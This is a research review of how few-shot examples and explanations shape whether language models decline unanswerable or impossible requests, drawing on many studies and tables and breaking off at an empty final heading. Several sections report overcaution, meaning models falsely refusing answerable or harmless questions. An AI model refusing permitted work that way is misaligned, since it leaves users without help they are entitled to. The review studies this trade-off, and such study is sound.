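In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in prompts with random ones, and performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points. They tested 12 models, including GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 examples. The small drop suggests that models don't learn mainly from the link between each request and its label.

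Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated text lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups tested, and replacing the real labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when models had to produce the label themselves. The examples seem to have helped mainly by showing which labels were possible and what the inputs looked like. The tasks were familiar ones, such as judging sentiment, so the models could often match inputs to labels without help. The result therefore also fits selection, and it does not mean that a developer can safely mislabel the limits of a new tool.

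The labels still have a strong influence when they are all the same. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six small models eight examples with identical labels, then a test item that needed the opposite label. Accuracy was at most 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Giving just one of the eight examples the opposite label raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0% to 42%.

In Llama-3.2-1B, one of these models, the middle layers still favoured the correct answer almost every time, but the later layers overrode it. A prompt containing only answered questions, like Lacker's, might suppress "I don't know" in the same way. However, these models had only been pre-trained. In one model trained to follow instructions, using its normal chat format reduced the accuracy gap to 18 points.

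Liu argues that such copying counts against the Bayesian account, because a Bayesian learner should treat varied nonsense labels as uninformative. When the examples had labels such as "foo" and "vex", four models gave those words 42% to 67% of the probability and the sensible answer less than 0.2%. But the labels could also be strong evidence for a task in which every answer comes from a list of nonsense words. The experiment counts against Bayesian accounts that leave out such tasks, but it does not rule out Bayesian updating in general.

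The mix and order of labels can matter too. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a small version of GPT-3 four film reviews labelled positive or negative. When three positive examples came before one negative example, the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. The model also favoured labels that were common in the prompt, but here the last label had more influence. With another set of examples, changing only their order raised accuracy from 54% to 93%.

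These biases often shifted the model's threshold without destroying its ability to tell the classes apart. With one prompt, GPT-3 called too many reviews positive at a cut-off of 50% probability, but raising the cut-off to 68% gave an accuracy of 94%. An unbalanced set of examples could similarly make a model too ready to decline, even if it still ranked requests sensibly from possible to impossible.

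Newer models vary in how strongly they show such biases. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) found weaker effects in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. *BiasICL* (2025) found that when models classified medical images, the share of positive answers rose almost linearly with the share of positive examples.

The effect of extra examples can also depend on which decision they show. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) studied models that grade other models' answers and tend to be lenient. Extra examples of acceptance made them much more lenient, while an equal excess of rejections left their verdicts close to human ones. Similarly, the effect of extra "cannot do" examples may depend on how readily a model declines to begin with.

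*Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (Sinha and McDonald, 2026) is the most direct test of how an unanswerable example affects current models. Sinha and McDonald tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 614 questions about radiology reports, including 154 that could not be answered from the reports. The instructions always allowed the models to mark a question as unanswerable. The researchers started with two answered examples, then added an unanswerable one at the end, explaining that the report did not mention the information.

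| Average across 13 models | Two answered examples | Unanswerable example added |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions answered | 17.1% | 14.3% |
| Answerable questions declined | 10.5% | 14.2% |

The models declined both answerable and unanswerable questions more often, roughly as expected if their threshold for declining had shifted but their ability to tell the two apart had not changed. The extra example produced 272 new abstentions on answerable questions. In three-quarters of these cases, the model's earlier answer had been good, meaning that it largely matched the correct wording. The models showed no clear tendency to withdraw their weaker answers, though the data could not rule out a modest one. The benefit was a net 55 fewer false answers, 34 of them from LLaMA 4 Scout.

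Sinha and McDonald tested only one unanswerable example, and it was the third and last in the prompt, so its content, number and position could all have contributed. Its explanation was generic. The question was about gallbladder stones, and the report described a stone in the bile duct of a patient whose gallbladder had been removed, but the explanation did not mention this related finding. A more specific explanation might have taught the models more.

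Flan-T5's large gain is consistent with the poor trade-off with the radiology prompt because the two prompts differed. Flan-T5's original prompt did not mention that it could decline, so an unanswerable example showed the model a new option. The radiology prompt already offered that option, so the example had less to add. Flan-T5 also gained almost nothing from an unanswerable example once its instructions mentioned that it could decline.

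The evidence is against giving every example in a prompt the same label or ending with a run of one label. Within those limits, the share of unanswerable examples partly sets the threshold for refusing, and no single share suits every use. Developers can include more of them if they are more worried about false answers, or fewer if they are more worried about false refusals.

### A limit the model knows nothing about

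Suppose the calendar tool leaves out meetings that other people have organised, and nobody has noticed. The user asks "Am I free at 3 pm on Tuesday?", and a colleague has arranged a meeting for that time. Nothing in the model's training, the prompt or the tool's output reveals the fault.

If the examples only select a behaviour, the assistant should say that the user is free, because the request looks like one it can fulfil. If they teach a rule, the result should be the same, since no example shows this limit. If they supply cues, the assistant might decline because the wording resembles an unanswerable example, or because the prompt has made it more likely to decline in general, but it would be just as likely to decline when the calendar was complete. Under all three accounts, the model should be unable to separate the affected requests from the others, so its AUROC should be about 0.5.

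The predictions differ once the developer discovers the fault and adds examples that explain it. If the model learns the rule, it should also warn the user when asked to "find a free hour on Tuesday", while still answering "When is my dentist's appointment?" A larger model or more examples should make this more reliable. If the examples mainly select a known behaviour, such as being careful with incomplete records, a plain instruction describing the fault should work about as well. If the model is mainly copying cues, it may decline any request containing the word "free" and miss the same problem when it is worded differently.

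## How much do the examples improve recognition?

Adding examples to a prompt can raise the share of unanswerable requests that a model recognises by more than 50 percentage points, or hardly change it. The gain depends on the model, on whether the instructions already allow it to decline, and on how researchers score its replies. Most published comparisons used models released before 2025.

### Examples compared with a bare question

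SelfAware, one of the larger test sets, has 1,032 unanswerable and 2,337 answerable questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) collected the unanswerable questions from sites such as Quora and kept only those that all three annotators judged unanswerable. Many concern personal taste, philosophy or unsettled science, such as whether we are alone in the universe. The researchers took the answerable questions from three existing sets, choosing those closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones, but the two groups do not form matched pairs.

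The models were tested with three types of prompt. The direct prompt contained only the question. The instruction prompt added that "The answer is unknown" is an appropriate reply to an unanswerable question. The example prompt replaced this instruction with three answerable and three unanswerable questions, each with a short explanation. The explanations for the unanswerable questions ended with "Thus, the answer is unknown."

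Both the instruction and the examples raised the F1 scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT models. The improvement was especially large for davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, which did 28% better with examples than with the direct prompt (apparently meaning 28 percentage points). Scores rose more steeply with model size when the prompt had examples. With instructions or examples, davinci's scores came closer to those of later versions that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. This is what one would expect if the examples drew out a behaviour that this training also encourages.

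Part of davinci's gain may come from the scoring. A program counted a reply as an abstention if it closely resembled one of 16 sentences, and the first of these was "The answer is unknown", the wording the examples taught. Models that expressed doubt in other words could lose credit. However, when the researchers checked the program on 100 of a later model's replies to direct prompts, it identified 85% of the uncertain ones, so missed wording is unlikely to explain most of the 28-point gain.

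F1 also doesn't show how the examples affected answerable questions. Because almost a third of SelfAware's questions are unanswerable, a program that declined everything would score 47. Yin and colleagues reported accuracy on answerable questions only for the instruction prompt, so davinci's gain could have come with many false refusals. A model may also not know the answer to an "answerable" question. GPT-4 answered only 43% of these questions correctly, yet the scoring would have penalised it for declining the rest.

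With the instruction prompt and no examples, GPT-4 reached an F1 of 75 on a sample of 100 questions, while two human volunteers averaged 85. Newer models still miss many unanswerable questions. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) reports that, without examples, DeepSeek-V3 declined 72% of them, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 declined 64%, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B declined 82%. These figures measure only recall, so they do not show that Qwen2.5-3B was better at telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones.

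### When the instructions already help

A developer can usually improve the instructions before adding examples, so it is more useful to compare examples with a good instruction. *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared several prompt wordings, each with and without three examples. The test used 113 multiple-choice questions about recent news, with documents from a web search. For 50 of the questions, the documents did not contain the answer, and the correct choice was "I don't know".

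The plain prompt contained the documents, the question and the choices. The most elaborate prompt added a written instruction, presented the documents as a statement by someone called Bob, and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion". This was meant to make the model rely on the documents instead of its memory. The researchers tested text-davinci-003, an early GPT-3.5 model, and the much smaller Llama 2 7B.

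| Model and prompt | Unanswerable questions correct, without → with examples | Answerable questions correct, without → with examples |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, plain | 31% → 73% | 100% → 100% |
| text-davinci-003, elaborate | 88% → 90% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama 2 7B, plain | 14% → 69% | 89% → 56% |
| Llama 2 7B, elaborate | 37% → 92% | 89% → 44% |

For text-davinci-003, better wording alone helped more than examples alone. Adding examples to the better-worded prompt gained the equivalent of one more correct answer. Flan-T5 showed the same pattern in Slobodkin and colleagues' tests.

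Llama 2's results on unanswerable questions are misleading on their own. It gained 55 points on these questions with either prompt, but lost 32 or 45 points on answerable ones, depending on the prompt. With the elaborate prompt, its accuracy over the whole set fell slightly, from 66% to 65%.

### What matched pairs show

Matched pairs, in which only one of two similar questions has an answer, give a sharper test. *Can NLP Models ‘Identify’, ‘Distinguish’, and ‘Justify’ Questions* (Agarwal, Patel and colleagues, 2023) presents QnotA, a dataset of 200 such pairs, 40 in each of five categories. In one pair, one question is which animal is at the top of the men's Wimbledon trophy, and the other is which fruit. Only the fruit question has an answer.

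GPT-3 had to judge whether each question had a definitive answer, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The researchers first gave it only a definition of the task and averaged the results over five wordings. They then added one matched pair, and finally *k* unanswerable and *k* answerable questions. They don't state the value of *k*.

| Category | Definition only | One pair added | *k* pairs added | People |
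|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete information | 88% | 72% | 76% | 97% |
| Future events | 53% | 62% | 65% | 73% |
| Incorrect information | 71% | 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Ambiguous | 56% | 59% | 55% | 84% |
| Unmeasurable | 70% | 69% | 91% | 73% |
| Average | 68% | 66% | 71% | 79% |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that examples improve performance, but the evidence is weak. One pair of examples lowered the average by two points, and *k* pairs raised it by three. Rewording the definition within a category typically moved accuracy by about six points, so a change of wording could easily produce a three-point gain. The paper also lists incomplete information among the categories that improved, although its figures show a fall from 88% to 76%.

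Without the unmeasurable questions, such as "What is the total weight of all the ants?", the average would have fallen by about one point instead of rising. Whether such questions are unanswerable is partly a matter of convention, since a scientist could estimate the answer. With *k* pairs, GPT-3 agreed with the researchers' labels more often than people did, so it may have learned from the examples which questions the researchers counted as unanswerable. A developer may want this, but it is different from getting better at spotting a missing fact.

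In a separate task, GPT-3 was given both questions in a pair and asked to choose the one with a definitive answer. It was right for 93% of the pairs about future events, compared with 53% when it judged such questions one at a time. Comparing two questions is easier than judging one, but the gap is large enough to suggest that GPT-3's outputs contained useful information and that its threshold was poorly set. Examples closed only part of this gap. For incorrect information and ambiguity, GPT-3 did about as well as guessing even when given both questions, and the *k* pairs did not improve its single judgements either.

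### Why results differ between models

In *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried Agarwal and colleagues' prompt with five pairs on two small open models, Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B. They tested the models on four of the QnotA categories and a new set of the same size called KUQP. The table gives average F1 scores out of 100.

| Model | QnotA, without → with examples | KUQP, without → with examples |
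|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 54.7 → 54.9 | 71.6 → 73.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.0 → 45.4 | 33.0 → 41.9 |

Deng and colleagues say that prompting methods are sensitive to the model and data, and do not consistently beat a prompt without examples. With this particular prompt, however, all four of their averages rose, though only one rose by more than three points. The effect was less consistent within categories. On QnotA questions with incomplete information, the same examples lowered Vicuna's score from 48 to 40 and raised Llama 2's from 40 to 49. A developer could not have used one model's results to predict which requests the examples would help the other handle.

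Models also differ widely in how often they decline before they see any examples. Wen, Howe and Wang (2024), in *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations*, told six models to reply "Unanswerable" when unsure, but gave them no examples. On SQuAD 2.0, GPT-4o declined 84% of the unanswerable questions and 5% of the answerable ones. The figures were 25% and 1% for Mistral 7B, and 82% and 45% for Llama 2 13B. The same examples would be unlikely to suit both Mistral, which rarely declined, and Llama 2, which often declined answerable questions.

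Results also vary by task. Flan-T5 declined 85% of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 but none of those in PubMedQA, a biomedical set in which the researchers counted questions with the official answer "maybe" as unanswerable. An average gain across many models and tasks is therefore a poor guide to what a developer can expect from one assistant.

### Do the examples have to include unanswerable requests?

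Park, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with In-Context Learning*, obtained a large gain using examples that included no unanswerable requests. They studied systems that search for documents before answering. For each question, the system retrieved five Wikipedia passages, and the researchers labelled the question unanswerable if automatic checks indicated that none of them contained the answer. They instructed the model to reply "unanswerable" in such cases.

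The researchers took the examples unaltered from the original SQuAD, in which every question has an answer in its passage. Each example therefore showed a passage, a question and a correct answer. The table gives accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches.

| Model | Type of question | No examples | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Unanswerable | 45.6% | 63.4% | 67.3% | 62.5% |
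| | Answerable | 41.5% | 41.5% | 42.6% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | Unanswerable | 35.6% | 36.7% | 39.5% | 40.8% |
| | Answerable | 58.8% | 60.0% | 62.7% | 62.7% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | Unanswerable | 31.1% | 39.8% | 42.0% | 37.5% |
| | Answerable | 67.3% | 66.0% | 67.3% | 67.9% |

With three examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo gained 22 points on unanswerable questions, while Llama 3 gained only four. On a second set, WebQuestions, three examples similarly raised GPT-3.5 Turbo from 31% to 57% and Llama 3 from 22% to 24%. Accuracy on answerable questions held up, so GPT-3.5 Turbo had not simply become more reluctant to answer.

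These results show that a prompt can improve recognition without unanswerable examples, provided that it includes instructions for declining. The researchers did not test prompts with unanswerable examples in this experiment, so such examples may still be useful. The results also qualify the Bayesian account, in which an answered question gives little evidence about whether the speaker declines impossible ones. The answered examples may have shown GPT-3.5 Turbo that answers had to come from the passages instead of its memory. If so, it would have been more likely to recognise when a passage contained no answer.

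The examples may also have taught the model to reply briefly. Park and colleagues checked only the first ten tokens of each reply for the expected answer, so a refusal in which the word "unanswerable" came later would count as an error, even if the model had recognised the problem.

Examples of the problem itself did help when the problem was less familiar. In a second experiment, the researchers inserted a passage that contradicted the others and told the models to reply "conflict" when passages disagreed. Given three examples of answered questions, Llama 3 recognised 15% of the conflicts in Natural Questions. Replacing one example with an example of a conflict raised this to 26%, and its accuracy on questions without a conflict stayed at 71%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's recognition rate rose only from 29% to 30%.

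Park and colleagues suggest that models benefit from seeing an example of such a conflict because they rarely encounter one in training. The same reasoning would apply to the calendar assistant's particular limits.

### Choosing similar examples

Park and colleagues compared random examples with examples chosen for their similarity to each question. Before matching, they masked the names of people, places and other entities, so that similarity depended more on a question's form than on whom or what it mentioned.

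Compared with random examples, similar ones mainly helped preserve accuracy on answerable questions. With three random examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on these questions fell from 41% to 37%, while with three similar ones it rose to 43%. Random examples gave slightly better results on unanswerable questions, at 70% against 67%. The difference on answerable questions was smaller for Llama 3, which answered 63% correctly with three similar examples and 59% with three random ones. It recognised 39% to 40% of the unanswerable questions with either kind.

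All of these examples were answerable. Similar unanswerable examples could have the opposite effect, as when GPT-3 rejected sensible questions that resembled the nonsense in Sabeti's prompt. A developer who selects examples automatically could reduce this risk by retrieving each unanswerable example together with its answerable counterpart.

### How many examples are enough?

The first example often produces most of the improvement. It accounted for 18 of the 22 points that GPT-3.5 Turbo gained on Natural Questions, and going from three examples to five lowered the result. Llama 3 improved slowly up to five examples.

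In a pilot study, Liang and colleagues found that a single unanswerable example was enough to make models decline and identify what was missing. Combining it with four answerable examples gave the best balance, so they used that mix to test three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from 2024. Their test set, Abstain-Test, has about 2,900 questions, including some with missing conditions or false premises.

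| Model | Unanswerable questions declined, without → with examples | Answerable questions declined, without → with examples | Answerable questions correct, without → with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9% → 59% | 19% → 23% | 49% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 46% | 13% → 13% | 62% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 57% → 66% | 12% → 15% | 72% → 71% |

Without examples, the 3B model declined answerable questions more often than unanswerable ones. With examples, it declined unanswerable questions more often than answerable ones, with only a few more false refusals, so the examples did far more than make it decline more questions overall. The model could already decline without examples, as it had for most of SelfAware's unanswerable questions. The examples may have helped it recognise a kind of unanswerable question that it had been missing.

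The 7B model's refusal rates hardly changed, while the 32B model gained nine points. The benefit therefore did not rise or fall steadily with size, even within one family of models given the same mix of examples. This makes it hard to recommend a fixed number of examples. A developer could start with one matched pair for each important limit, then add more only if tests on new requests show an improvement.

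### Tests on newer models

Few published experiments compare prompts with and without examples on models from 2025 or 2026. Such models may still need help, since *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that even leading models struggled to abstain and that larger models were not reliably better at it.

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (*Knowing When to Abstain*, 2026) tested a range of models, including GPT-4.1 from 2025, on multiple-choice medical questions. In some versions of the questions, they removed details needed to find the answer, added an option to abstain, or did both. For the prompts with examples, they selected several questions and answers similar to each test question.

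The examples barely changed how often the models abstained and improved accuracy only slightly. Adding an explicit option to abstain affected abstention much more than removing the details did. The examples had little effect even though the models had much room to improve. In a sample that human annotators reviewed, with details removed and the option available, the models abstained in only 13% of the cases where the annotators thought they should. When the models did abstain, the annotators agreed 71% of the time.

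Sinha and McDonald's radiology test also covered newer models, with instructions that already let them decline. For these models, adding an unanswerable example raised false refusals slightly more than it raised recall.

Both studies used medical questions, and neither built its prompts from matched pairs. They give little reason to expect a large gain from giving generic examples to a current model whose instructions already cover abstention, but they leave open whether carefully matched examples would help such a model learn limits specific to one assistant, such as which calendars it can read.

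## What do the explanations add, and are the model's own reasons correct?

Several prompts in these experiments included explanations as well as labels for the unanswerable examples. Yin and colleagues, for instance, wrote an explanation for each of their six examples. Results from such prompts show the combined effect of the examples and explanations. To measure the effect of the explanations alone, researchers have to test the same examples with and without them, and few have done so for requests that a model should decline.

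### Two meanings of "negative example"

Researchers use the term "negative example" in two ways. It can mean a reasonable request followed by a wrong answer, which shows the model a mistake to avoid. For example, a prompt might include a question about how many calories are in a box of four bags, each holding 20 cookies of 20 calories each. The wrong answer, 100, follows, with an explanation that the mistake was to divide by the number of bags instead of multiplying. The term can also mean a request that the model should decline, followed by a good refusal, such as the calendar assistant's reply when asked to email Priya.

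An explanation may add little in the arithmetic example, because a model can often find the mistake by comparing the wrong answer with the right one. It can add more in the email example, because the label "cannot do" does not show whether the assistant lacks an email tool, Priya's address or permission to contact her.

Most of the evidence concerns wrong answers to reasonable requests. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, collected 1,616 language tasks, such as classifying or rewriting text. Each task has a written definition and examples of correct and incorrect outputs, each with a short explanation. The researchers trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on different combinations of these parts, then tested each version on 119 new English tasks, using the same combination in the prompt. Scores out of 100 measure how closely the model's output overlaps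 with a reference answer.

| Contents of the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| Definition only | 45.0 |
| Definition and one correct example | 52.4 |
| Definition and two correct examples | 54.3 |
| The same, with two incorrect examples added | 54.3 |
| The same, with explanations added as well | 52.6 |

The incorrect examples made no difference, and the explanations lowered the score by 1.7 points. The researchers trained the model on each type of prompt, so the result is not purely about in-context learning. They suggest that the model may have been too small to benefit from explanations, and leave open whether more powerful models would.

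Larger models did not benefit from explanations either in *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context* (Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested seven models released before 2025, including Llama 3 70B and Command R+, on four mathematics datasets. Each prompt contained eight questions with correct worked answers. One version added nothing else, another put a wrong answer before each correct one, and the third also included an explanation of each mistake, written by GPT-4. The models had to judge answers or single steps, correct wrong answers, or solve new problems.

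Prompts with wrong answers but no explanations beat prompts that also included explanations in 88% of the combinations of model, dataset and task. On average, they led by 6.2 points at judging answers, 1.9 at solving new problems and 2.2 at correcting answers, where explanations might seem most useful. Prompts that included wrong answers beat prompts with only correct answers in 85% of cases.

Alazraki and colleagues also had four annotators rate 300 of the explanations that the models wrote when judging answers, from 0 (poor) to 2 (good). The average was 1.01 when the prompt contained explanations, 0.98 when it contained only wrong and right answers, and 0.68 when it contained only right answers. The models could apparently work out what a good explanation of a mistake should contain by comparing wrong and right answers.

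A model could also infer a limit from a matched pair in which the assistant drafts an email but declines to send one, so some of the explanations in the calendar prompt may be redundant. However, a model cannot check which tools it has been given in the way it can check arithmetic. Explanations should therefore be most useful for limits that the model has no other way to discover, though neither study tested this.

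### Explanations of refusals

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) provides more relevant evidence, although its examples concern harmful requests, which a model should decline, rather than requests it cannot fulfil. Kim and Kim divided refusals into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. They then prompted two small models with three ordinary examples and two refusals. The refusals contained only the statement, only the explanation, or the statement followed by the explanation.

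The researchers measured false refusals with harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as where to shoot a good photo. The table shows the share of these questions that the models answered.

| Content of the two refusals | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 61% | 52% |
| Statement and explanation | 59% | 47% |
| Explanation only | 83% | 70% |

Adding an explanation after the stock statement did not help. Removing the statement and keeping only the explanation helped a lot, and the models still complied with at most 6% of harmful requests in either test set. The value of an explanation may therefore depend on what comes before it.

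Kim and Kim fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on similar refusals. Moving the stock statement from the beginning of the refusal to the end raised the share of harmless questions answered from 40% to 56% for Llama and from 52% to 60% for Mistral. The share was also higher when explanations named the requested action than when they referred vaguely to "this kind of behavior" (75% against 63% for Llama, and 84% against 75% for Mistral). Compliance with harmful requests rose by one to five percentage points.

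Fixed wording caused problems even when it did not express a refusal. When every explanation in the safety training data began with "Thank you for asking!", the share of harmless questions that Llama answered fell from 65% to 45%. The model had probably learned to associate the phrase, and the warning that followed it, with words common in harmful requests. These results favour the format of the calendar prompt, where the explanations are specific, vary in wording and come before the label.

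Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models*, studied impossible requests. Their benchmark has 1,050 matched pairs of image-editing requests. In one type of pair, the model has to draw a path through a maze, and changing a single cell blocks the only route. Without special training, none of the eight models tested declined more than 1.7% of the impossible requests. In their written reasoning, the models usually treated the edit as possible or changed the task without saying so.

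The researchers then fine-tuned one of these models on about 38,000 matched pairs, training it to first explain whether the edit was possible. It declined 93% of the impossible requests and fewer than 1% of the possible ones. When they trained it on generic refusals instead of explanations for the impossible requests, it declined only 80% of them, and its success rate on possible edits was 66% rather than 74%. Training on explanations also improved results on the false-premise questions in FalseQA.

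Both results come from fine-tuning, which can use thousands of explanations to teach a model what to check. It is unclear whether six explanations in a prompt would have a similar effect. Writing out the reasoning first does not always help. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tested models on questions about a robot's surroundings, and reasoning before answering marginally improved recognition in small models but slightly worsened it in larger ones.

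### Teaching a model to be specific

Explanations may improve the reasons a model gives even if they do not improve its decisions. Liang and colleagues measured both when they tested three Qwen2.5 models with and without examples. Even in the prompt without examples, they told the models to say "I don't know" to an unanswerable question and then ask for the missing information or explain the problem.

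| Model | Unanswerable questions declined with a correct reason, without → with examples | Share of those refusals with a correct reason, without → with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1% → 44% | 6% → 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2% → 37% | 5% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 31% → 60% | 54% → 91% |

The 7B model is the most informative case. The examples hardly changed how often it declined, but its reasons went from almost always inadequate to usually correct. Counting only refusals would not have shown this improvement.

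Liang and colleagues did not test the same examples without explanations, so the gain may have other causes. One possible cause is the format of the reply, because the grader read only what came after "I don't know". A model that identified the missing fact in its reasoning but did not repeat it in its reply got no credit. The format still matters to users, who cannot use a reason that appears only in hidden reasoning.

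In a study of about 600 people, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that participants viewed refusals less negatively when the system explained them, whether it refused often or rarely. A wrong explanation may also make a refusal more acceptable, so it matters more that the explanation is correct.

### Checking whether a stated reason is correct

The simplest way to score a reason is to have the model choose from a fixed list, such as the six refusal codes in *RefusalBench*. Because more than one code can apply, the instructions rank them, and the model should choose the highest-ranked one that fits. Codes are easy to grade, but they don't show whether the model has identified the right missing fact.

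Liang and colleagues therefore compared the free-text reasons with reference explanations. For each unanswerable question in Abstain-Test, DeepSeek-V3 wrote a short account of what was missing or wrong. A separate model, o4-mini, then judged whether the tested model's reason identified the same main defect. Two people rated 100 of the reasons to check these judgements. They agreed with each other on 94%, and their final verdict matched o4-mini's on 86%. Because o4-mini tended to be stricter than the people, it may have underestimated how many reasons were useful.

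One of their examples shows how a model can correctly decline to answer but give the wrong reason. The problem is to find *x*² + *y*, given that *x* is positive and cos(arctan(*x*)) = *x*. Since cos(arctan(*x*)) equals 1/√(1 + *x*²), *x*² must be (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. But there is no information about *y*, so the problem has no single answer. A model that says "I don't know" has made the right decision, but if it then asks for more information about *x*, its reason is wrong, because that information would not make the problem answerable.

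Such mismatches were common in some models. Without examples, Llama 3.1 8B declined 34% of the unanswerable questions in Abstain-Test but never gave a correct reason. DeepSeek-V3 declined 58% and gave a correct reason for 86% of those, though it may have had an advantage because it wrote the references. It still did badly in some subjects. In biology, it declined 72% of the unanswerable questions but gave the expected reason for only 4%.

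Liang and colleagues also trained a model called Abstain-R1 to give correct reasons. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B on about 4,600 written responses, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. For an unanswerable question, the model earned 0.3 points for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 if its reason matched the reference. For an answerable question, it gained a point for a correct answer and lost one for saying "I don't know".

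| Version of the 3B model | Unanswerable questions declined | Declined with a correct reason | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain-R1 | 68% | 55% | 20% |
| No reward for correct reasons | 65% | 50% | 17% |
| No initial fine-tuning | 65% | 9% | 13% |
| No penalty for false refusals | 82% | 64% | 36% |

The version without initial fine-tuning learned to decline about as often as the others but could seldom say why, so knowing when to decline and explaining the reason are partly separate skills. The version with no penalty gave the most correct reasons, but only because it declined far more questions of both kinds. A high rate of correct reasons can therefore come with many false refusals.

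In Shi and colleagues' image-editing test, declining impossible requests and explaining why improved together. Their fine-tuned model declined 93% of the impossible requests and gave the verified reason for 92% of them, so almost all of its refusals had the right reason. Every impossible request in its training data came with a specific explanation.

### Vague reasons and hidden conflicts

A refusal can also give no real reason. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, asked three small open models 900 questions that the accompanying images could not answer. They sorted the refusals by whether they cited a lack of evidence in the image, cited safety or gave neither reason, and called the last group generic.

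The researchers tried several instructions without giving the model any examples. One was to refuse and explain why if the image did not provide enough evidence. Another was simply to refuse, with a brief explanation, if the request "should not be answered". The table gives results with the instruction placed before the question.

| Model | No added instruction | Instruction about evidence | General instruction |
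|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 14% refused, 62% of them citing evidence | 41% refused, 77% citing evidence | 55% refused, 67% citing evidence |
| InternVL3-8B | 27% refused, 70% citing evidence | 65% refused, 84% citing evidence | 57% refused, 71% citing evidence |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35% refused, 71% citing evidence | 65% refused, 86% citing evidence | 56% refused, 78% citing evidence |

Models asked for an explanation did not always give a relevant one. With the general instruction, between a fifth and a third of refusals were generic. Naming the relevant ground for refusal in the instruction made the reasons more specific, even for InternVL3-2B, which refused less often with that instruction. The explanations in a few-shot prompt could work the same way, by showing the model what counts as a reason.

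An instruction can also lead a model to give the wrong reason. When the researchers told Qwen2.5-VL-7B to refuse dangerous requests, it cited safety for up to 22 of the 900 questions, all of which were harmless but unanswerable. If the researchers had counted only refusals, these responses would have passed as successes.

Even the evidence-based category is broad, since it does not require the model to say which evidence is missing. Naming the obstacle is harder when it lies outside the request. Kim, Jang and Kim (2026), in *PACE*, built a set of 3,249 requests to a personal assistant that has about 2,000 recorded facts about each user. Roughly half of the requests conflict with a few of those facts. In one case, the user asks to register for an exam at 7 pm, but their workshop ends at 6.10 pm, they must collect their identity documents from a hotel by 6.30 pm, and the exam centre is 45 minutes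 away.

An assistant that cited only the workshop would give an incomplete reason, because the workshop ends 50 minutes before the exam. The commitments together make the plan impossible. Some of the other conflicts concern what an assistant should do rather than what it can do, as when a user wants to take a friend with a shellfish allergy to a seafood restaurant.

Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini compare each reply with a reference reason. A panel of human annotators agreed with 93.5% of its verdicts in a sample of 600. The researchers tested models with only the relevant facts and with the user's whole record. These are the results for requests with a conflict:

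| Model and facts supplied | Right decision and reason | Right decision, faulty reason | Wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, relevant facts | 93% | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whole record | 72% | 10% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, relevant facts | 77% | 3% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, whole record | 56% | 9% | 35% |
| Qwen3 4B, relevant facts | 79% | 2% | 18% |
| Qwen3 4B, whole record | 31% | 14% | 55% |

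When the models received only the relevant facts, 2% to 4% of their correct decisions had faulty reasons. With the whole record, this rose to 12% for Gemini, 14% for GPT-5.4-mini and 31% for Qwen. Finding the obstacle was therefore a large part of the difficulty. Examples in a prompt cannot find it for the model, although they might show it where to look. Gemini was better than GPT-5.4-mini at catching conflicts in the whole record, but it also made the wrong decision on more of the requests without a conflict (18%, compared with 4%).

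A correct reason can still mislead if it is incomplete. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examines explanations of denied requests and points out that when a denial has several grounds, someone told only one has no sign that another exists. Suppose a user asks the calendar assistant to email Priya a list of the times she is free on Friday. If the assistant mentions only that it cannot send email, the user may ask for a draft, and then find out that it cannot see Priya's calendar either. An example whose explanation names two obstacles could teach the assistant to check for more than one.

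### Does the reason reflect what caused the refusal?

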